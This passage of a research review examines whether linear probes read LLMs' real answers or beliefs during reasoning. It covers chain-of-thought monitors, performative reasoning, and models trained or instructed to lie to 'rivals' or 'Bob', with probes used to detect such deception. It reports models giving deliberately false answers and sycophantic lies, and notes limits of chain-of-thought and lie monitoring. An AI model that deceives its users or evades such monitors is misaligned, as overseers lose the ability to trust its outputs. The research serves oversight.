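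On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise these patterns with a performativity rate. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy during the reasoning and average the difference between the slopes. A rate near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the internal readings improved.

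| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where their accuracy was lower (68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS). Poor transfer could make reasoning on hard questions look less performative than it is. But it can't be the main reason for the contrast with MMLU, because forced answering, which needs no training, gives nearly the same rates.

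The early gap on MMLU is partly inevitable. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to give no answer until the text favored one. At the first token of reasoning there is no text to judge from, so the monitor can't do well however honestly the model reasons. The gap does show that a good answer was available early, but that answer wasn't hidden. When R1's probe and forced answer disagreed near the start of an MMLU response, the forced answer was right more often, so one could have learned as much by interrupting the model and asking for its answer.

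Two of R1's responses show that an early answer may or may not be final. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of option B before the reasoning began and stayed there, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The other question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first gave the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. By step 37, the Python 2 answer had looked as settled as the one about the New World Order.

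In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in one answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were less than half as common in these responses (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the others). The researchers conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from how the responses were grouped, since a response in which the model changed its answer can't be in the confident group. The researchers also found that these steps didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

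In practice, the probe is useful for stopping reasoning early. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, presumably for other thresholds. Early stopping works because the probe is well calibrated, and it would work equally well if the early answers were only good guesses.

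Probes could predict larger models' answers earlier. For versions of R1 distilled into smaller models, the best probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion. A large model may be able to recall an answer that a small model has to work out.

### Replacing the reasoning

If a model has decided before it reasons, changing the reasoning shouldn't change its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this and also used probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They asked five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. They shuffled which letter meant yes, so a probe for yes and no couldn't work just by detecting the letter.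 The probe used the difference between average states at the colon in "Let's think step by step:".

They then took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with an ellipsis or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answer changed by ellipsis | Answer changed by false reasoning |
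|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

Probes performed best on tasks where reasoning helped least, and the other four models showed broadly the same pattern. On logical deduction, the probes for those four models had AUCs of only 0.69 to 0.78. The pattern fits the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

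The last two columns make it less clear that the model had already decided. On anachronisms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly and the model hardly needed its reasoning, yet a false argument overturned 70% of its correct answers. Across the five models, this figure ranged from 52% to 78%. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the early answer as one the model holds until something contradicts it, which is close to what most people would call a guess or, at most, a provisional opinion.

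On the sports questions, the probe's AUC was 0.956, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed half of the answers. The probe evidently predicted the answer that the model would reach by reasoning. The ellipsis is unusual text, however, and may have pushed the model towards one of the two answers regardless of the question.

The researchers also steered the models by adding the probe's direction at every generated token. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length. The random directions also flipped many answers when added strongly, because a model that can no longer reason increasingly guesses, and a guess on a yes-or-no question flips the answer half the time.

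Steered models sometimes invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed. At other times they reasoned correctly and ignored the result. In one response, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that invented premises show that the model can still reason towards a fixed conclusion, and that ignored reasoning shows that it reached its answer another way. But in a sample of 200 flipped responses, a language model judge found only 47 with invented premises and a valid conclusion, and 40 with sound premises and an invalid conclusion. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either, which looks more like damage from the steering.

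The intervention also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have directly influenced the choice of "yes" or "no". That effect alone would explain the response about limes. The researchers acknowledge this and leave open whether the intervention changes an earlier commitment.

GPT-OSS 20B, the only model in the study trained specifically for reasoning, behaved differently. The probe's AUC on anachronisms was still above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that models trained for reasoning depend more on what they write. The steering method may also be unsuited to this model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its parts, which they thought called for a different technique.

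### The next word and the final answer

A probe applied during reasoning may also pick up the word the model is about to write. A model that weighs several options has to name them, and the hidden state just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to produce it. If that name happens to be the final answer, the probe will score well by predicting the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained the same kind of probe at the same position to predict two targets, the candidate the model was about to mention and its final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which no surface feature identifies the right candidate. They used only responses that ended in the right answer, and read the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one. The two targets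 therefore always differed at these positions.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.221. The chance levels were 0.234 and 0.186. They differ because the next mention is always a wrong candidate here. With K candidates, a probe that learned only to exclude the right one would still find the next mention once in K − 1 tries. The *emission gap* allows for this:

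emission gap = [accuracy on next mention − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

K varies between puzzles, so the formula uses the average of each fraction. The gap is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70, for Qwen and 0.575 for Llama 3.1 8B. A positive gap means that the next mention is further above chance than the final answer.

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. It had fallen to 0.389 two tokens after the mention. Someone who probed only the position one token before the mention might have concluded that the model had decided.

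A low score could also come from an insensitive probe. To check, Han and colleagues added a signal for the right candidate to the states and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without any added signal. So the states contained little information about the final answer in the form of the added signal, though they could contain it in another form that this probe doesn't detect.

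There is no reason to expect an early decision on these puzzles. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer no better than chance, so the model presumably had to work it out in its written reasoning. It is also unsurprising that a state just before a name identifies that name. The experiment is useful as a control because a researcher who finds a readable answer during reasoning can fit a probe to the second target and check whether the next word explains the result.

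### The reverse result on MMLU

When Han and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, they decoded the final answer better than the next letter mentioned. They used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* and tested it wherever the next letter mentioned, within 64 tokens, differed from the final answer. They compared each probe with a baseline that always guessed the most common letter. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next mention by 0.230.

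The next word can't explain this result, because the final-answer probe was already 0.402 above its baseline before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. The final-answer and next-mention scores aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing. Even the best single letter for each question would match only 57.7% of the next mentions.

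The comparison with DecisionDepth changes the model, the task, the positions and the probe, so we can't tell which of them reversed the result. The researchers tried to find out by running two models on both tasks with the same method, but on DecisionDepth the new probes for the next mention didn't train properly. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their error on the training data, so there were no accuracies to compare. A different probe had read the same kind of target at 0.966, so the problem was probably the new probes or their training.

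Other controls failed too. In an earlier test on a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, a probe trained on shuffled labels for the next option scored 0.426, when chance was 0.333. Models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order, so the next letter is partly predictable without any information about the question. The researchers therefore didn't count that test as evidence, although its gap of 0.422 looked like a confirmation. They also tried steering, and first checked whether it could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment.

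One exploratory intervention did work. It replaced the state before one candidate's name with a state from before another's. The next mention changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. So what the model is about to mention can change without affecting its final answer, at least when it has room to keep reasoning and recover.

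### A decision that becomes readable only at the end

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a task where linear probes could not read the model's choice for most of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.631. The probes did about the same, with an AUC of 0.664 before the reasoning and between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. At the end of the reasoning, their AUC was 0.976.

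On a version of the model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, the probe reached an AUC of 0.997 at the end of the prompt. This is expected, because that model's decision is the very next token. The AUC of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning warrants the same caution, because by then the text may already state the decision, and the model is about to output it.

The flat stretch before that is more informative, because it suggests that the model didn't begin with a decision and then justify it. But the test used linear probes on single tokens. Such probes also missed nearly everything in the middle of R1's responses, and an attention probe might find the decision earlier. The test used 196 examples and no positions between 75% and the end. In complete conversations, rather than short reconstructed ones, there was also a modest signal before the reasoning began, and the text baseline didn't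 explain it.

To check whether the reasoning influenced the decision, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway. This changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, the model spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, so any disruption pushed it towards speaking. After allowing for that, the first half of the reasoning still moved decisions modestly towards those the model made with the full reasoning. The ellipsis test on sports questions had no filler control, so a similar shift could account for some of its changed answers.

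The tool-calling study found an AUC above 0.9 before any reasoning, while this one found almost no signal beyond the text baseline. The tasks may differ in how much thought they need, since a request for the weather needs little when a weather tool is available. The text baseline also matters, because without it an AUC of 0.664 might have been mistaken for a weak early decision.

### Telling a decision from a guess

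The definition of *decided* should be able to exclude a guess. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed from the point where it gives the right answer when asked directly and keeps giving it at every later point tested. By this standard, the models it studied usually committed only near the end of their reasoning, although probes could read partial results much earlier. The paper recommends comparing probes with the model's answer margins and checking whether the preference lasts.

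Checking whether an early answer persists can rule out some guesses, including R1's early answer to the Python question, but not a guess that the reasoning independently confirms. Such a guess stays the same from start to finish, just as a decision would. Telling them apart requires an experiment that makes the early answer and the reasoning disagree.

Suppose a probe's early reading is B, and the reasoning also leads to B. A researcher changes only the model's internal states at the end of the prompt, so that the model answers C when asked to answer immediately. The researcher then either supplies the original reasoning, cut off before it names an answer, or lets the model generate new reasoning.

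| What follows the changed early state | If the early state is a decision | If it is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning for B | C | B |
| New reasoning by the model | C | Usually B |

The top row is the clearer test, because if the answer is C despite reasoning that supports B, the early state determined the answer by a route that bypasses the text. An answer of C is harder to interpret in the bottom row, because a guess can also bias the reasoning that is supposed to check it. In both rows, the immediate answer must be C, since otherwise a final answer of B might only mean that the intervention failed.

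The two successful steering studies don't provide this result, because both kept steering the model while it reasoned and answered. The closest evidence comes from Cox and colleagues, who gave the model false reasoning but left its early state unchanged. By that test, the answers about anachronisms were mostly guesses, even though probes could predict them almost perfectly. The answers about social norms were firmer, with 10% to 38% changing, but this may be partly because it is harder to write a convincing false argument about whether an action is acceptable.

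## What does a probe read when the model is told or trained to answer otherwise?

On an ordinary benchmark, a disagreement between a probe and a model's output is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the hidden states should contain. Researchers can make this easier by training or instructing the model to give false answers. They then know both the true answer and the false one the model should give, so they can check which one the probe matches when the two differ.

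### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of two-option questions, one set at a time. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false.

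The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe that tracks the truth should keep giving Alice's answers there, while one that tracks the output should switch to Bob's. They measured the result as a share of the gap between truthful and untruthful behaviour:

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 0.89, the average AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is 0.53, the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts when it is scored against the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two, or an AUC of about 0.85. It appended each of the two possible answers to the prompt and applied logistic regression to both resulting states together. Logistic regression on the last token of the prompt alone recovered 81%.

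In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers. On average, the best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied a good deal, and the same method recovered only 40% on the science questions of SciQ.

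Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, but later ones sometimes switched to the model's output. The late layers still encoded the truth, since a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's own prompts reached an AUC of 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as in Alice's prompts (0.867). The late probes failed because they were trained on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe learns.

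Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's. These probes didn't follow the model's output either, which suggests that Bob's answers are readable even when the model is answering as Alice. So when a probe finds a different answer from the one the model gives, that answer isn't necessarily true.

### Instructions to lie

Prompting alone can produce this pattern, without fine-tuning. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used system prompts to tell the model either to be honest or to lie, then trained probes under one prompt and tested them under the other. Up to about layer 23, many probes transferred with high accuracy, in some cases 90%. After that, accuracy fell as low as 10%. On a true-or-false question, 10% accuracy means that the probe still separates true from false quite reliably but with the labels reversed. The probe weights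 fitted under the two prompts pointed in similar directions before layer 23 and in opposite directions afterwards.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% and Gemma 2 9B's from 98% to 16%. Mistral 7B mostly didn't follow the instruction and was still 92% accurate. In the Llama and Gemma models, linear probes could predict the instructed output under all three prompts. They conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer.

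That may be correct, but these probes can't show it. The researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the instructed output is "True" exactly when the statement is false. Reversing the sign of the weights therefore turns a probe for the instructed output into an equally accurate probe for the truth. High accuracy under that prompt alone could mean that the probe reads either one.

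### When "true" and "as instructed" are the same label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt redefines which letter means 0, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

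| Who asks | True value | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical. A researcher who trains a probe on allies alone gets exactly the same probe whether they meant it to find the truth or the answer called for. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In the rival rows the columns are opposites, so for any such probe

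AUC for the answer called for = 1 − AUC for the truth

A probe that scores an AUC of 0.1 against the true answers therefore scores 0.9 against the answers the model was told or trained to give. Someone who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

A toy example shows how a probe trained on a model's answers to allies can be wrong about every rival. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the true value, and the second is +3 or −3 depending on the answer the model will give. With allies, the two entries agree, so the states are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Regularised logistic regression penalises large weights, so it relies more on the larger entry and ends up with weights proportional to (1, 3). These weights classify every ally case correctly. When a rival asks and the true value is 1, however, the state is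 (1, −3) and the score is 1 − 9 = −8. When the true value is 0, the score is +8. The probe is wrong both times, although the first entry still records the truth. If the second entry had been half as large as the first, the probe would have been right for both allies and rivals. This might be why inversions tend to occur in late layers, where the state increasingly reflects the coming output, though Jayabahu's experiments don't test that explanation.

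Adding rival trials labeled with the true value solves the problem in the toy case. The second entry now matches the label half the time, so its weight goes to zero. Jayabahu found the same in real models. In the table, both probes read the last layer, and their AUCs measure how well they rank the true value on held-out rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
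|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe must be reading the true value from something in the state other than the answer called for and the user's identity. The true value matches the answer called for when the user is an ally and is the opposite when the user is a rival, so no weighted sum of that answer and the user's identity can produce it in all four rows of the game.

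The ally-trained probes also reached 1.000 at some earlier layer in every model where they later inverted. This agrees with the results for Alice and Bob and suggests that choosing a middle layer can prevent some inversions even without data from rivals. But a researcher who has only ally data can't confirm the chosen layer is safe.

### The limits of mixed training

Training on both kinds of trial requires examples of the model answering falsely, along with the true answers. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples. Mixed training also used about twice as many examples as ally training, and Jayabahu didn't compare the two with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels.

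The prompt states the value of the flag, so a probe with an AUC of 1.000 may be reading a value copied from the prompt. In a second version of the game, the model has to work the value out. For example, the prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the value is 1 if P holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUC of 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the model computed something. But the models played this version less reliably. In one run, Gemma lied to rivals 55% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73% of the time, and three attempts to train a model by reward to play it failed.

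Mixed training also separates the labels only in the contexts it includes. For example, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B, reading the state at the answer "Yes" or "No" to simple science questions. When the prompt included an "opposite day" announcement and two examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed too. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, which is essentially mixed training, and used the new probe for the rest of the study.

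They replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, Gemma's accuracy on questions about the subject fell from 78% to 0%, and the new probe's scores for those questions also inverted. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe still worked. The probe had learned to ignore one kind of reversal but failed on another, and only for the topics of the conversation, so a test on general questions wouldn't have revealed the failure.

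### Playing a character

In another replayed conversation, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's scores swung back and forth with the side it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores reflect a role rather than a change in what the model believes. The scores changed much less after science fiction stories that the model had been asked to write.

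Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the same question with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. For each of 15 characters, they collected false statements the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The researchers applied truth probes at the end of each statement and rescaled the scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

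They had Llama 3.3 70B play the characters using a system prompt, examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. They also used Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on its own reflections in that role. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Besides using probes, they tested whether a model would defend a false claim when told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and whether it would reason from the claim when answering another question.

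| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on answers in character made the model claim the character's identity 98% of the time but hardly changed the probe's scores. When the character was set by a system prompt or by examples in the prompt, the probe also scored the character's false beliefs close to other falsehoods. Emergent misalignment changed the probe's score most, although that score is for different statements, mainly ones that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. The 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from layer 30, where the paper's standard probe, trained on plain text, was at chance on statements in chat format. At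 layer 56, where the probe did transfer to chat format, the score for the characters' false beliefs rose by 0.20 relative to the matched falsehoods, so the effect is probably real.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of what the model believes. Their results give some reason for concern. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, which had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above the average falsehood. A model trained on modern text has presumably learned that there is no aether, but statements about the aether are plausible and common in old books.

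The probe scores did correlate with behaviour, but only weakly (0.21). Models defended about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. Plausibility could explain this correlation just as well as belief, since a plausible claim is easier to defend.

Both studies conclude that ordinary role-play doesn't change what a model believes, although the scores barely moved in one and moved with every change of role in the other. Differences in design may explain some of this. Lampinen and colleagues supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply to each question and read the model's internal state at that reply, after a conversation in which the model seemed to have argued a position over several turns. The historical study mostly read isolated statements in the user's turn. But if stable and changing scores both count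 as evidence for role-play, the probe results provide little of the support for that conclusion.

### Other wordings and other tasks

Truth probes can also give reversed readings without any lying or role-play. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This looks like aliasing again, because the training statements are true exactly when the city and the country belong together, and "not" reverses that. By the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds of statement correctly.

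Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probes. For simple facts, the directions fitted with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and probes trained without it did much worse at some layers when it was added. But a probe trained on sums with one operation ranked simple facts with an AUC of 0.96 without the question, and the corresponding probe with the question reached 1.0.

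Harder tasks were a bigger problem. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 when tested on the same task with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Poulis and colleagues didn't record the models' own answers, so they can't rule out that the models were unable to do these tasks at all.

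*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail. In its experiments, the domain-specific directions worked better for steering than the general ones. It also found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of falsehood, so a probe trained on factual errors may miss sycophantic lies.

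A probe can fail under a new prompt for reasons unrelated to what the prompt says. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained probes with one prompt and applied them after adapting the prompt by training. Their score on a measure that combines precision and recall fell from between 0.77 and 0.83 to between 0.16 and 0.73. Padding of the same length, with no adaptation, caused a similar loss. A researcher should therefore test a harmless instruction of the same length before attributing a drop to an instruction to lie.

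### Using a probe on a different version of the model

A probe trained on one version of a model may no longer fit the next. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested this by training truth probes on unmodified models and applying them unchanged to versions trained on synthetic documents that describe an invented reality. For Qwen3 14B, the AUC on true and false statements in chat format fell from 0.978 to 0.899 on average, and to 0.835 in the worst of four cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.982 to 0.939. The AUC fell less, to 0.949 for Qwen and 0.979 for Llama, when the researchers trained the update on the base model, from before post-training, and then added it to the chat model.

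The drop was larger for Qwen on a subject close to the new documents. The old probe's AUC for telling real people, companies and objects from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the model's answers had changed too. It now gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real, up from 3%. The AUC therefore doesn't show whether the old probe had become worse at reading the model or correctly reflected that the model now distinguished fact from fiction less well.

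*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can still work when the underlying directions rotate, and cites earlier work in which probes trained on base models often transferred to instruction-tuned ones.

Training a new probe for each version to correct for drift can itself create differences. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only trials with allies. The probes' AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe, trained under another instruction and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both the new probe and the unchanged one scored perfectly on allies, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored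 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986.

It seems best to report results from both the unchanged probe and a new one, because the unchanged probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated value to the version in which the model had to work the value out, they fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Sturgeon and colleagues reported both for emergent misalignment, which had rotated the truth direction considerably (the cosine between old and new was 0.58). The old probes showed at least as large a shift as the new ones, so the rotation can't explain the result. For Open Character Training, results from the old probe confirmed that the characters' false beliefs scored higher, but not that modern truths scored lower.

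### From disagreement to deception

When a probe in these experiments gives the true answer and the model gives a false one, the true answer can be recovered from the model's state. With a suitable mixed probe, the reading is also unlikely to merely reflect the expected output. This evidence is far from enough to show that the model meant to deceive anyone, even though earlier work called confident disagreements of this kind "deception."

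The Llama and Mistral models in the table of results from Jayabahu's game answered allies correctly but gave every rival the same value, regardless of the flag. About half of their answers to rivals were false, and in each of those cases the mixed probe disagreed with the output and was right. The probe could read the flag's true value even though that value did not affect what the models told rivals.

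The Gemma model that lied to every rival, by contrast, must have used the right answers to produce the wrong ones, because it was wrong every time on questions with two balanced answers. We can infer this from its behaviour without a probe. The mixed probe adds little to the explanation, since pushing the hidden states along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Although the model's false answers depended on the truth, it gave them because training had rewarded it for doing so. A model playing opposite day also has to use the truth to answer falsely, but the user asked for false answers and isn't misled.

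A probe trained directly to detect lying faces the same problem with its labels. Researchers often train such probes by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others. The label then records the instruction, and it matches actual lying only as often as the model obeys:

agreement = [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive] / 2

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are how often the model lies under each instruction, in cases where the deceptive one calls for a lie. Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the label for whether it was told to lie matched the label for whether it lied in 78.5% of cases. If a model always obeys, the two labels always match, and we can't tell from the data whether the probe detects lies or instructions to lie. A probe that detects instructions could miss lies the model tells without being told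 to, which are the ones that people worried about deception most want to catch.

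## Should the probe's top option count as the model's answer?

A model's answer, in the ordinary sense, is what it outputs in reply to a question, so a probe's top option isn't the model's answer. Researchers who prefer the probe usually want to learn something else, such as what the model believes or knows. Whether they can learn that from the probe's top option depends on what counts as a belief and how they plan to use the reading.

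### One poker hand

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play games with hidden information, including a three-player version of poker with 20 ranked cards. Just before the model acted, a linear probe on its middle layers estimated an opponent's card, and the researchers also asked the model directly. Across the games, the probes were more accurate than the models' replies in four of five comparisons. But the models' actions followed the probes' estimates only weakly, and acting optimally on those estimates would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games.

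Suppose an opponent holds card 17. The probe's top option is 17, but the model replies "6" when asked, and it calls the opponent's bet while holding a 12.

If answering is an act, the model's answer is 6, the number it gave when asked about the card. Similarly, a quiz contestant who thinks of the right name but says a wrong one has answered wrongly. This view makes the case easy to decide, but it doesn't distinguish between a mistake, a bluff and a habit of naming low cards. Anyone who holds this view must also specify which act counts as the answer, because a different prompt or decoding rule might have produced a different number.

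If a model's output can differ from what it has worked out, 17 is the better candidate. Some evidence supports this. The researchers trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt. For two of the hidden quantities in their simpler games, it stayed near chance while the probe did well, so the models had evidently computed something. But the researchers trained the probe on the true values, and they define a belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can decode when the model acts. By that definition, a model that is firmly mistaken about the card doesn't have a false belief, and its mistake shows up only as probe error. They say that this game-theoretic usage needn't match the philosophical one. Nothing the model did in this hand fits 17 either, because a player who believed it would normally fold a 12.

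The model may have no single answer. Its estimate, reply and bet may come from partly separate pathways, which would also explain why probes and outputs sometimes do better on different questions. If so, no single estimate of the card should explain how the model responds to many different questions about it.

The remaining position is that the right readout depends on the purpose. Someone predicting the reply wants 6, and someone trying to learn the card wants 17. Someone checking for a bluff needs both numbers and some reason to think the model was relying on 17. This seems right, but it is useful only if we can tell when a probe serves a given purpose.

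### The case against early belief probes

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes such tests. The two philosophers had earlier tried two methods of reading beliefs from LLaMA 30B, an early open model, and found that both failed in basic ways.

The first method, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small neural network on hidden states for true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. These probes did well on subjects they weren't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of six probes did worse than chance. The two researchers trained new probes on all the original statements, including the test sentences without "not", and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still did poorly on negated science facts. Overall,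 accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

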